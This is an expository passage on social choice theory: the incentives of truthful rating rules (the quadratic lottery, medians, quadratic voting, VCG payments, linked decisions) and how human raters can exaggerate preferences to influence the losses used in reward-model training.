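A higher report makes her second choice more likely to win, but at a rising price. When her report stands at 0.2, a slightly higher one takes a fifth of the second choice's extra probability from her favourite and the rest from her last choice. At 0.9, nine tenths comes from her favourite. A rater who really values her second choice at 0.6 therefore gains by raising her report until it reaches 0.6 and loses by going further. If her true value is $\alpha$ and she reports $\beta$, her expected utility is

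$$\frac{4-\beta^2+\alpha(1+2\beta)}{6} = \frac{4+\alpha+\alpha^2-(\beta-\alpha)^2}{6},$$

which is highest when $\beta=\alpha$.

A rater who exaggerates loses little under the lottery. If she reports 1 instead of 0.6 and is drawn, she loses less than 0.03, and in a group of 100 she has a one in a hundred chance of being drawn. The lottery removes any gain from exaggerating, but it gives a careless rater almost no reason to work out her true value.

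The lottery is worse for the group. Even if all the raters have the same favourite, that option loses at least a third of the time. If a shared favourite always won, Hylland's theorem would apply and the rule could not use $\alpha$.

### Stakes and continuity

The quadratic lottery compares a rater's gaps only with each other, so it ignores whether she has more at stake than her neighbour. Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016), in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, prove that this limitation is almost universal among truthful rules. If a rater's utilities are all multiplied by ten, her preferences between lotteries stay the same. If the two sets of utilities led to different lotteries, she would always report the set that gave her the lottery she preferred. A truthful rule can therefore treat the two reports differently only if she is indifferent between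 those lotteries. Ehlers and colleagues show that such exceptions are vanishingly rare, and that there are none if the rule is *continuous*, meaning that a small enough change in a rater's utilities changes the probabilities only slightly.

This makes it impossible to guarantee much welfare when stakes can differ without limit. *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (2015) describes $m$ raters who each want a different one of $m$ options and place no value on the others. Under any rule, at least one option wins with probability at most $1/m$. If the stakes of the rater who wants that option grow a millionfold, a strategyproof rule can't raise the option's chance in response, so it secures little more than $1/m$ of the possible welfare. Choosing an option at random does as well in the worst case.

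Ehlers and colleagues also prove a stronger theorem, under which a truthful rule can't even depend on how the gaps between a rater's own utilities compare. The theorem requires the rule to be *uniformly continuous*. This means that for any tolerance, there is a single margin such that any two reports with the same ranking produce lotteries within that tolerance of each other if the reports differ by less than the margin. Take two raters with the same ranking, whose utilities are (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0). Dividing all the utilities by a thousand leaves both lotteries unchanged, but the reports become (0.001, 0.0009, 0) and (0.001, 0.0001, 0). These are almost identical, so their lotteries must be too. Dividing by ever larger numbers shows that the two lotteries must be exactly the same.

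A uniformly continuous, strategyproof rule can therefore use only rankings. This result does not apply to the quadratic lottery, which is continuous but not uniformly so. How much the theorem counts against using intensity depends on whether uniform continuity is a reasonable requirement, and *Ordinality in Random Allocation* (2025) calls it strong. The requirement is restrictive only because raters may report utilities very close to zero for every option. Range normalization rules out such reports, and the quadratic lottery then changes smoothly across all permitted ballots.

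### The best guarantee for three options

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen measure how much welfare strategyproof rules lose. Using range-normalized utilities, they divide a rule's expected total utility by the total for the best option. A rule's *guarantee* is the lowest value of this ratio across all possible preferences. Range voting would have a guarantee of 1 if raters were honest, but no strategyproof rule for three or more options and three or more raters can reach 0.94.

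Their proof needs only three raters:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Second rater | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Third rater | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |

To secure 94% of 2.3, a rule must choose A at least 54% of the time. The first rater's expected utility is then at most 0.54 × 0.7 + 0.46 × 1, or about 0.84. If she instead claims that A is worth almost nothing to her, A's reported total falls to 1.6 and B becomes the best option with 2. The rule must then secure 94% of 2, and every lottery that does so gives her a true expected utility of at least 0.88. She gains by lying, so the rule isn't strategyproof.

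Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen regard 0.94 as a weak bound, and the best rules they found fall well short of it. For three options and a large number of raters, they obtained the following results:

| Rule | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| An option chosen blindly at random | 0.333 |
| A random rater's favourite | about 0.5 |
| The best strategyproof rule that uses only rankings | between 0.616 and 0.641 |
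| The quadratic lottery alone | 0.618 |
| The quadratic lottery 71% of the time, a random rater's favourite 29% of the time | above 0.660 |

The last rule beats every strategyproof rule based on rankings, although it uses only one ballot. For example, suppose three raters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. Each option comes first once, second once and last once, so a rule that uses only rankings and treats all raters alike and all options alike must give each option a one-third chance. But suppose also that the third rater likes A almost as much as C, while the other two like their second choices barely more than their last. The totals are then about 2 for A and 1 for each of the others, so choosing at random yields an average total of 1.33. The quadratic lottery picks A 44% of the time, which raises the average to 1.44.

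The improvement is small, and few committees would accept the rule that achieves it. Even when everyone agrees on the best option, the rule chooses a different one at least 24% of the time.

### Many options

With more options the guarantees become very poor. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen propose a rule that uses only rankings. Three quarters of the time, it picks any of the $m$ options at random. Otherwise it draws a rater and picks at random from her top $\sqrt m$ options, rounded down. Its guarantee is at least

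$$0.37\,m^{-3/4}.$$

The two parts of the rule cover different cases. If the best option has a fairly low total, or if raters like many of the options, a blind choice does well enough by comparison. If neither is true, many raters must rank the best option near the top, and the second part has a reasonable chance of selecting it.

For 100 options, the formula guarantees about 1.2% of the best total, compared with 1% for a blind choice. With 53 options or fewer, it guarantees less than a blind choice does. The formula is a lower bound for the worst case, so the rule will often do much better, but the bound is a weak guarantee of welfare.

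Lee (2013), in *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes*, raised the guarantee to the order of $m^{-2/3}$. His rule picks a random rater's favourite half the time, and otherwise picks at random from a random rater's top $m^{1/3}$ options. Lee describes this as the best possible apart from a constant factor, but Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen proved the upper bound he relies on only for rules that use just rankings and rules that use a single random ballot. It leaves open whether a rule that combines the intensities on several ballots could do better.

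Later work suggests that such rules offer little benefit when there are many options. According to the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), Bhaskar and colleagues found that the best truthful lotteries are essentially ordinal. These lotteries also do as well as the best ordinal rules that aren't truthful, to within factors that grow only logarithmically with the number of options. The results assume that each rater's utilities add up to 1, so they don't settle Lee's question exactly. But they suggest that with many options, most of the loss comes from ignoring intensity, and that also requiring honesty adds comparatively little.

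### Honesty as an equilibrium

A designer can make more use of intensity by relaxing the honesty requirement. Under Kikuchi and Koriyama's weaker standard, honesty only has to be each person's best choice on average when everyone else is honest. Their theorem still rules out full efficiency without a dictator, but it allows partial improvements.

Kim (2013), in *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules*, constructs one. He assumes that raters' preferences are independent, that their intensities follow the same pattern, and that no option is more popular than another before the votes come in. With three or more options and at least five raters, some rule that uses intensity then has an honest equilibrium and produces more total utility on average than any rule based on rankings. (The result also holds for two or four raters under an extra condition.)

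In Kim's simplest example, two raters choose among three options, and each rater's value for her second choice is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The best rule based on rankings is the Borda count, which gives the second choice half a point. Under Kim's rule, each rater says whether her second choice is worth more or less to her than about 0.71. That option gets 0.85 points if she says "more" and 0.35 if she says "less", and the option with the highest total wins.

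The cutoff makes honesty worthwhile. Averaged over the other rater's honest ballots, saying "more" raises the second choice's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. The rater's favourite loses about 14 of those points and her last choice loses about 6. A rater who values her second choice at 0.707 (roughly 14/20) is therefore indifferent between the two answers. One who values it more does better by saying "more", and one who values it less does better by saying "less".

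The average totals show how much each kind of information is worth. The two middle figures are Kim's, and the others follow from the same assumptions:

| Rule | Average total utility |
|---|---|
| A random rater's favourite | 1.500 |
| Borda count | 1.583 |
| Kim's rule | 1.625 |
| The best option, if someone knew the true utilities | 1.639 |

The Borda count already comes within 4% of the maximum, and Kim's rule recovers three quarters of what it loses. Rankings do much better here than in the worst cases of Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, because extreme combinations of preferences are rare when preferences are drawn at random. These averages therefore offer little reassurance to a designer whose rule must withstand the worst case.

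Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, relax the standard differently, counting a lie as successful only if it would raise a rater's expected utility under every set of intensities that fits her ranking. This permits rules that always elect the option that would beat every other in a two-way majority vote, if there is one. But these rules still use only rankings, and a rater who knows her own intensities may gain from a lie that would hurt someone with the same ranking but different intensities.

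Kim's rule also depends heavily on what raters believe about each other. If two of the options are known to be popular, honest voting may not be an equilibrium even under the Borda count. And a rater who learns how the other rater will vote may gain by lying even when all of Kim's assumptions hold. Suppose she ranks the options A, B, C and values B at 0.6, so that her honest answer is "less". If she learns that the other rater ranks them C, B, A and will also say "less", answering honestly leads to a coin toss between A and C, which is worth 0.5 to her. If she says "more" instead, B wins for certain and she gets 0.6.

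## Medians, vote budgets and payments as remedies

The impossibility results for truthful rules assume that raters may have any preferences, that no money changes hands, and that the group makes a single decision. A designer who can relax one of these assumptions can do more to discourage exaggeration.

### Averaging when everyone has an ideal result

Sometimes a group has to settle on a number, such as a thermostat setting or the rating of one chatbot answer. Each member may have an ideal value and like the result less the further it is from that value in either direction. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. A colleague who would be happy with 18 or 24 degrees but hates 21 does not have single-peaked preferences.

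Suppose five raters have ideal results of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1. Each may report any number from 0 to 1, and the result is the average of the reports. Honest reports average 0.5. This is too high for the rater who wants 0.4, so she lowers her report, while the rater who wants 0.9 raises hers. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, describe each rater's best reply. If the other reports contribute $S$ to the average, a rater with ideal $b$ wants to contribute $b - S$. Her report counts for a fifth of the average, so she should report $5(b - S)$, or the nearest end of the scale if that number is outside it.

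The reports settle at 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.4, exactly the result the third rater wants. The two raters who want a lower result are already reporting the minimum, and the two who want a higher one are already reporting the maximum. According to Renault and Trannoy, such a game always has a single equilibrium result. They credit Bilodeau (1994) with proving that no group of raters could all gain by changing their reports together.

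In a large group with equal weights, nearly everyone who wants more than the result reports 1, and nearly everyone who wants less reports 0. The result $y$ is therefore the point where the share of raters who want more than $y$ equals $y$. For instance, if the result is 0.6, 60% of the raters want more than 0.6.

This limits how far exaggeration can move the result from the average ideal. If a share $y$ of the raters have ideals of at least $y$, the average ideal is at least $y \times y$. So when the average ideal is 0.5, the result can't be higher than the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. The same argument from the other end of the scale gives a minimum of about 0.29.

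When most people want something near one end of the scale, exaggeration can pull the result towards the middle. In one of Renault and Trannoy's examples, on a scale from 0 to 1, 60% of raters have ideals spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and the other 40% want exactly 0.4. The average ideal is 0.28, but strategic rating increases the result to 0.4. Those who want 0.4 can raise their reports to 1, while the others have little room to go lower.

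There is some evidence that people behave this way in practice. French firms may divide a compulsory training tax among several schools, which makes each school's share a weighted average of the firms' choices. Renault and Trannoy report that firms, especially small ones, typically give everything to one school. But they cite an experiment by Marchese and Montefiori in which people misreported only moderately, and the results fell between those predicted for honest and strategic behavior.

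### The median and its phantom votes

If the same five raters use the median instead, the result is 0.4 when everyone is honest. The rater who wants 0.9 can't raise it by reporting 1, because her report is already above the median. She can change the result only by reporting less than 0.4, which would move it further from her ideal. The same reasoning applies to every rater, whatever the others report, so the median is strategyproof.

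Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, used this property to justify the median when people have single-peaked preferences and report only their ideals. He also found all the other strategyproof rules that treat raters alike and can produce any result. Each of these rules takes the median of the real votes and some fixed "phantom" votes, as Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) explain in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*.

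Adding fixed "phantom" votes can make the median less winner-take-all. If three raters want 0 and two want 1, the ordinary median is 0. Adding phantoms at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 raises the median to 0.4, the share of raters who want 1. Jennings and colleagues prove that evenly spaced phantoms give the only strategyproof rule that is proportional in this way.

Renault and Trannoy's formula for the strategic average is the same median with the same phantoms. A group that takes the median with evenly spaced phantoms therefore gets the result that averaging would produce among strategic raters, without anyone having to work out how much to exaggerate.

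An ordinary median does not depend on how far the losing side is from the result. If the raters who want 0.9 and 1 both wanted 0.5 instead, the median would stay at 0.4, while the average of honest ratings would fall from 0.5 to 0.32. Renault and Trannoy trace this difference to two ideas of balance. The average stays the same if two raters' ideals move equally far in opposite directions, while the median stays the same if one new rater who wants 0 and another who wants 1 join the group. No rule can have both properties and also adopt any ideal that all raters share.

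How much welfare is lost by ignoring distance depends on how raters' losses grow as the result moves away from their ideals. If every rater loses one point per unit of distance, the median gives the smallest possible total loss. But if the raters who want 0.9 and 1 lose ten points per unit while the others still lose one, the median stays at 0.4, where the group loses 11.6 points in total, compared with 3.1 points at 0.9.

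### When median grades choose a winner

Conitzer and colleagues compare the average and the median using people who rate a chatbot's answers from 0 to 10. One evaluator thinks an answer deserves a 3, and two others give it a 6. Honest ratings average 5, but the first evaluator can pull the average down to 4 by reporting 0. The median is 6 either way. Conitzer and colleagues add that the median is strategyproof only if a rater's sole aim is to bring it closer to her own rating.

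That condition fails when the ratings determine which of several options wins. Under *majority judgment*, a voting method that Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed, voters grade every candidate and the one with the highest median grade wins, with a further rule for ties. Consider a rater who slightly prefers X to Y:

| | Her honest grade | The other four grades | Median if she is honest | Median if she gives X 10 and Y 0 |
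|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 3, 4, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Y | 7 | 4, 5, 8, 9 | 7 | 5 |

A voter prefers X but thinks Y deserves a 7. If she grades honestly, Y wins, but she can make X win by giving Y a lower grade. She cares only whether Y's median is higher than X's, not whether it is close to 7.

Majority judgment still gives her less power than a sum of scores would. However low she grades Y, its median can fall only to 5, the next grade among the other ballots. She also can't help X by raising its grade, because her 8 is already above its median. In general, when a rater prefers X but Y has the higher median, she may be able to lower Y's median or raise X's, but never both. She can lower Y's median only if her honest grade for Y is at least that high. Her grade for X is higher still, so it is already above X's median and raising it has no effect.

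Much of this protection comes from ignoring how strong people's preferences are. At the dinner party, bridge has a median of 6 and music a median of 5, so bridge wins when everyone rates honestly. Mr. Smith can't change this, however strongly he prefers music.

### Buying votes at a rising price

*Quadratic voting* makes raters pay for influence. In a choice between two options, each rater can buy any number of votes for either option, including fractions, and pays the square of that number in dollars. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. The option with more votes wins, and in the usual version each rater's payment goes to the others in equal shares.

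Suppose a rater would pay $g$ dollars to get her preferred option, and each extra vote has a chance $p$ of changing the result. Her expected net gain from $v$ votes is

$$p\,g\,v - v^2$$

The next vote is worth $pg$ to her and costs about $2v$, so she should keep buying until

$$v = \frac{p\,g}{2}$$

If $p$ is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to how much they care, and the side with the larger total value wins. Exaggeration doesn't pay because the cost rises faster than the benefit. A voter who bought twice as many votes as this would double her expected benefit but quadruple her cost, leaving her no net gain.

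The exact shape of the price matters. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, compare rules that charge $v^a$ for $v$ votes. A rater then buys an amount proportional to $g^{1/(a-1)}$. Suppose that at the dinner party the points are dollars, so that Mr. Smith would pay $8 for music and each of the others would pay $1 for bridge. Music is worth more in total if he faces three mild bridge players, but bridge is worth more if he faces 20:

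| Price of $v$ votes | Mr. Smith's votes for each vote a mild guest buys | Winner against 3 mild guests | Winner against 20 mild guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v^{1.5}$ | 64 | Music | Music |
| $v^2$ | 8 | Music | Bridge |
| $v^3$ | 2.8 | Bridge | Bridge |
| $v^{11}$ | 1.2 | Bridge | Bridge |

Lalley and Weyl prove that a quadratic price for votes is the only kind that gives the better result for every combination of voters' values. As the price approaches a fixed amount per vote, power goes to whoever cares most, because anyone who values a vote at more than its price keeps buying. As the price rises more steeply with each additional vote, everyone buys about one vote and the rule becomes majority voting.

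### Who thinks their votes will matter

The argument for quadratic voting assumes that everyone has the same $p$ and treats it as fixed. This is unrealistic in a small group. If all four guests believe that $p$ is 1/4, Mr. Smith buys one vote and each of the others buys an eighth of a vote. But if Mr. Jones knew what the others had bought, he could make bridge win by buying slightly more than three quarters of a vote. This would cost him about 56 cents and bring him $1, so quadratic voting is not strategyproof.

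Large groups come closer to the ideal, though not because $p$ becomes equal for everyone. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) studies voters whose values are drawn independently from a known range. If the two sides are evenly matched on average, people buy votes almost in proportion to their values.

If one side is ahead on average, most people still buy votes roughly in proportion to how strongly they feel, but an occasional extremist on the losing side may buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. The equilibrium depends on this threat, because without it voters would see almost no chance of a close result and would buy hardly any votes, and a single person could then buy the election cheaply. In an electorate of $N$ people, the chance that such an extremist exists is roughly proportional to $1/N$, so the expected welfare loss approaches zero as the electorate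 grows.

Lalley and Weyl also cite laboratory experiments in which people bought votes roughly in proportion to how much they valued the outcome, with some noise. They recommend more small-scale trials before anyone uses the system for high-stakes political decisions.

### Collusion and unequal wealth

A group can pay less under quadratic pricing by splitting its purchases among its members. Ten votes cost one person $100, but ten people who buy one vote each pay only $10 in total. Weyl (2015) explains a second advantage of collusion in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*. A person who buys votes alone ignores the benefit to others on her side, while a group that acts as one takes it into account, so a group of $M$ people buys $M$ times as many votes as its members would buy separately. If ten people would each have bought one vote, together they buy ten each, or 100 instead of 10.

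Each member then has a strong incentive to cheat the group. In this example, an extra vote is worth $2 to every member, so a member who secretly bought one vote instead of ten would save $99 and give up an expected benefit of only $18.

Weyl estimated how many people it would take to corrupt a vote the size of California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage. If nobody suspected collusion, three to seven of the most extreme voters might be enough. If members also had to have no reason to break the agreement, the group would need nearly 100 people. These figures come from approximations, not full proofs, but they suggest that a large electorate alone offers little protection against a small, loyal and secret group.

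Measuring preferences in dollars solves the problem of utility's arbitrary scale, but it gives extra weight to people who can easily spare the money. Suppose two people care equally about a decision, but a dollar matters ten times less to the richer one. She is willing to pay ten times as much and therefore buys ten times as many votes.

Some designers therefore replace money with an equal budget of credits for each voter. In a single choice between two options, the credits don't reveal how strongly voters care, because a voter with no other use for her credits will spend them all. Everyone then casts the same number of votes, and the majority wins.

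Credits become informative when voters must divide them among several decisions. Suppose a voter has 25 credits and faces two decisions, with gaps of 3 and 4 points, and an extra vote is equally likely to matter in each. She does best by buying three votes on the first and four on the second, which costs 9 + 16 = 25 credits. If she put everything into the second decision, she would get only one more vote there and lose all three on the first. Under cumulative voting, where each point buys as much influence as the one before, she would put all her points on the second.

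But someone with gaps of 30 and 40 points would cast the same votes. Equal credits show which decisions matter most to a voter but not whether she has more at stake than other people. Range normalization has the same limitation.

Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, apply credits to a single election with several options, in which people may also buy votes against an option. They prove that a voter can gain by ranking another option above her favourite. Suppose she likes X best, Y second and Z least, but X has no chance. With 25 credits, she can best help Y beat Z by buying three votes for Y and four against Z, which leaves nothing for X. Under range voting, she could give X the top score and still help Y against Z as much as possible.

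### Charging raters for the harm they cause

The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism* makes honesty the best policy whatever other people report. Raters state what each option is worth to them in dollars, and the option with the highest total wins. Each rater then pays for the loss that her report causes everyone else. If $x^*$ is the winner, rater $i$ pays

$$t_i = \max_x \sum_{j \neq i} s_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} s_j(x^*)$$

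The first term is the highest total the others could have had without her, and the second is the total they get with the actual winner.

If everyone at the dinner party reports honestly, music wins by $24 to $19. Without Mr. Smith, the other three would have chosen bridge, which is worth $18 to them, over music, which is worth $15. He pays the $3 difference and is still $5 better off than if bridge had won. The others pay nothing, because music would still have won if any one of them had been absent.

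If Mr. Jones exaggerates by reporting $10 for bridge and nothing for music, bridge wins. Without him, the others would have had music, which is worth $19 to them, instead of bridge, which is worth $13. He must pay the $6 difference for a change that is worth $1 to him.

This works for any set of reports. After paying, a rater is left with

$$\Big[u_i(x^*) + \sum_{j \neq i} s_j(x^*)\Big] - \max_x \sum_{j \neq i} s_j(x)$$

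She can't affect the last term. The expression in brackets is her true value for the winner plus everyone else's reported values for it. If she reports honestly, the rule chooses the option that maximizes this sum, so she can't do better by lying.

The money can't simply go back to the group. Suppose the other three guests shared Mr. Smith's $3 equally. Mr. Jones could then claim a gap of $5 between bridge and music instead of $1. Music would still win, but Mr. Smith's payment would rise to $7 and Mr. Jones's share from $1 to about $2.33. Lalley and Weyl (2018) object that the mechanism can require large and unpredictable payments, so it depends heavily on real money and is unfair to poorer people in the same way.

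Collusion is an even more serious weakness because, as Weyl points out, it takes only two people. If Mr. and Mrs. Jones both report $10 for bridge and nothing for music, bridge wins. It would still win if either of them abstained, so neither is pivotal and neither pays anything. They each gain $1. Mr. Smith ends up $5 worse off, because he loses music, which was worth $8 more to him than bridge, but no longer has to pay $3.

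### Rationing strong claims across many decisions

A group that makes many decisions can limit exaggeration without charging anyone. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005, final version 2007), Jackson and Sonnenschein propose letting each rater claim a strong preference only as often as she would be expected to have one.

Their simplest example has two raters. In each decision, each rater prefers one of two options by 1 or 2 points. Both directions and both strengths are equally likely, and independent across raters and decisions. The group wants to choose the option with the larger total and toss a coin to break ties. If it makes only one decision, both raters will always claim a 2-point preference, so every disagreement will end in a coin toss.

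Suppose there are two decisions, and each rater must label one of her preferences strong and the other mild. When raters disagree, a strong preference beats a mild one. A rater gets her way 62.5% of the time on the decision she labels mild and 87.5% of the time on the one she labels strong. The extra 25 percentage points are worth half a point to her where her gap is 2, but only a quarter of a point where it is 1. She therefore does best to put the strong label on the decision with the larger gap.

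A rater whose preferences are both strong or both mild must still misreport. In a longer version of the paper, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004) looked at cases where the raters disagree and one cares more than the other. Separate votes choose the wrong option in half of these cases, and linking two decisions reduces this to a quarter.

More decisions reduce the error further. With 100 decisions, each rater gets 50 strong labels. Her true number of strong preferences typically differs from 50 by about five, so she must mislabel about 5% of her preferences. With 10,000 decisions, the figure is about 0.5%. The share she must mislabel shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of decisions. For two people bargaining over many items, *A note on linked bargaining* describes a more refined mechanism that approaches full efficiency much faster.

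Jackson and Sonnenschein prove a far more general result. They start with any rule that is ex ante Pareto efficient, meaning that no other rule would be better on average for some raters and worse for none. When many independent copies of the same decision are linked, there is an equilibrium in which everyone is as truthful as her quota allows. As the number of copies grows, the average utilities in every equilibrium approach those the rule would give if everyone were honest. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel corrected one of the bounds in a 2022 comment, but the theorem still holds. Kikuchi and Koriyama, whose own theorem rules out efficiency for a single decision without a dictator, cite linking as a way to achieve it approximately.

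With more than two raters, the mechanism also guards against collusion. If a group's claims are suspiciously correlated with another rater's, the mechanism replaces the group's claims with random ones. The group's gain from coordinating then disappears as the number of decisions grows. A quota would also help the three raters who blocked each other's proposals, because none of them could claim to lose 5 points when she really lost 1.

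These results depend on the designer knowing how often each rater has strong preferences. If Mr. Smith cares intensely about 90 decisions out of 100 but has only 50 strong labels, he must label 40 of those preferences mild. A higher quota for him would be fair if his feelings are real, but he has an incentive to ask for one even if they are not. The quota can show which decisions matter most to him, but the designer needs some other way to find out how strongly he feels overall.

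The decisions must also look alike to the raters in advance. If Ann knows that Bob agrees with her about the decision she cares about most, she gains nothing by using a strong label there. She will use it on a decision she cares less about, where Bob may disagree, so her labels will no longer show what matters most to her.

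## How a rater can gain by exaggerating in reward model training

A developer who trains a reward model needs a rule for combining many people's feedback into one set of rewards. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, argue that this rule is a voting system, even if the developer doesn't think of it as one. The rule takes the form of a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the current rewards fit the raters' answers. Training adjusts the rewards to minimize the loss, so the formula for the loss determines how much more a strong answer moves the rewards than a mild one.

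Suppose Ann slightly prefers answer A to answer B, while Bob prefers B about twice as strongly. If only Ann and Bob judge this pair, B should get the higher reward. Ann can often make A win instead, but how she does it depends on the kind of feedback the developer collects.

### Scores for single answers

The most direct method asks raters to score each answer and fits the rewards to the scores by squared error:

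$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the score a rater gave to answer $y$ to prompt $x$. When several raters score the same answer, the best-fitting reward is the average of their scores. If Ann scores A and B at 6 and 5, and Bob scores them at 4 and 6, the averages are 5 and 5.5, so B gets the higher reward. If Ann reports 10 and 0 instead, the averages become 7 and 3, and A gets the higher reward.

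This is range voting, except that a reward model scores a new answer by its resemblance to earlier ones. Ann's scores for a few answers about taxation can therefore change the rewards of many answers that no one has rated.

### Comparisons with a stated strength

Many developers instead show raters two answers and ask which is better and by how much. Let $\Delta$ be the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and let $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the curve in the Bradley-Terry formula. The plain Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, ignores the stated strength. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, list three common ways of including it. The table applies them to Ann, who honestly calls A "slightly better", and Bob, who calls B "better". The last two columns give A's reward minus B's when the loss is as small as possible:

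| Method | Loss for one comparison | Both honest | Ann says "much better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Margin, with $m$ = 1, 2 or 3 | $-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$ | -0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weight, with $m$ = 1, 2 or 3 | $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | -0.69 | 0.41 |
| Soft label, with $p$ = 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95 | $-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ | -0.20 | 0.20 |

With a margin, training keeps pushing the two rewards apart until the chosen answer is well ahead. When two raters disagree, A's lead settles at half the difference between their margins. Weighting a comparison has the same effect as repeating it, so "much better" counts as three votes and "slightly better" as one. A soft label of 0.75 treats Ann's answer as if 75% of people would choose A. Under all three methods, Ann's exaggeration makes A win when it would otherwise lose.

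Meta used a margin for its Llama 2 models. It tried values of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for labels from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better", and a smaller set of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the margin made the reward model more accurate on clearly different answers but pushed rewards towards the extremes, especially when the margin was large. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the data grew.

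Margins can also come from scores. *UltraFeedback* (2023) describes a reward model whose margin is the difference between two answers' ratings. The developers rescaled the margins to at most 1 because their datasets used different rating scales. This evens out differences between datasets but not between raters within a dataset, so a rater who spreads her scores more widely still gets larger margins.

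Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose all these numbers by intuition. Their method learns from the data how large a reward gap goes with each label. If all raters say "much better" too readily, the method can learn to attach only a small gap to the phrase. But it learns one set of thresholds for everyone, so when other raters use the phrase honestly, a lone exaggerator still benefits from the large gap attached to it.

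Another approach is to have a language model, not the rater, judge the strength of each preference. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes an earlier method, INF-ORM, in which GPT-4o judges how much better the chosen answer is, and the comparison gets a weight of 1, 3 or 10 accordingly. A rater therefore has no strength to exaggerate. If human raters made this judgment, exaggeration would be very attractive, because "much better" would count ten times as much as "slightly better".

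### What a company does with the labels

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset published by NVIDIA (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators judged each of about 40,000 pairs on a scale from -3 to 3, with no 0, and justified each choice in a sentence or two. The researchers kept the three labels that agreed most, then averaged and rounded them. They discarded a pair if those three labels differed by more than 2 points. Their reward model used the weighted loss, so a stronger average gave a pair more influence.

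These filters limit exaggeration but don't prevent it entirely. Suppose three annotators give a pair honest ratings of 1, 1 and 2, which average 1 after rounding. If one of them changes her 1 to a 3, the labels are still close enough to pass the filters, and the average rises to 2, which doubles the weight of the comparison.

An annotator can also remove comparisons she dislikes. If her two colleagues both answer 1, she can answer -2, which creates enough disagreement for the researchers to discard the pair. In a larger panel, she can remove a pair by answering that neither response is valid, since one such answer is enough.

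Differences in labelling habits can have the same effect as exaggeration. Scale AI's annotators, who handled the general, science and coding prompts, often produced average ratings near 2 or -2. Another company's annotators handled the multilingual prompts, and their averages clustered around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the answers more alike. If the training explains the difference, the weighted loss gives Scale AI's comparisons more influence than they should have.

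Graded comparisons don't clearly produce better reward models than scores. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that the best model of each kind scored about 93 on a standard benchmark. Many developers use neither. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents training on plain pairs of chosen and rejected answers as the canonical method.

### Amounts of money

To prove that rankings are not enough, Whitfill and Slocum imagine two chatbots that differ on only two prompts. One gives better medical advice, and the other writes better emails. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one cares more about medicine and the other about email. Their rankings are identical however many comparisons they collect, so any training method must choose the same chatbot for both, and one developer gets the chatbot that is worse at what they care about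 more.

Whitfill and Slocum therefore ask raters for the most they would be willing to pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. If $w$ is the amount for moving from answer $y$ to answer $y'$, the loss is

$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

Five raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, made more than 25,000 judgments. They said each judgment took about 6% to 10% longer when they had to name an amount.

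Besides finding that the amounts carried information the choices lacked, Whitfill and Slocum tested whether training on them led to better chatbots. They compared direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on choices without a separate reward model, with a version that uses the amounts:

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better of two models that differ on three prompts, according to the rater | 83.3% | 90.3% |
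| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, counting only differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The amounts barely changed how often the chatbot favoured the preferred answer. They mainly shifted its successes towards prompts that raters considered important and away from style. In a separate test with simulated preferences, training on the size of each preference gave an average reward 50% higher than training on choices.

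These results assume honest reports. Because Whitfill and Slocum set out to serve a single developer, their raters are there more to provide measurements than to vote. They cite research that found no major difference between hypothetical and real payments, but that research doesn't show what people would report if naming a higher figure, which they would never have to pay, could influence a chatbot they use.

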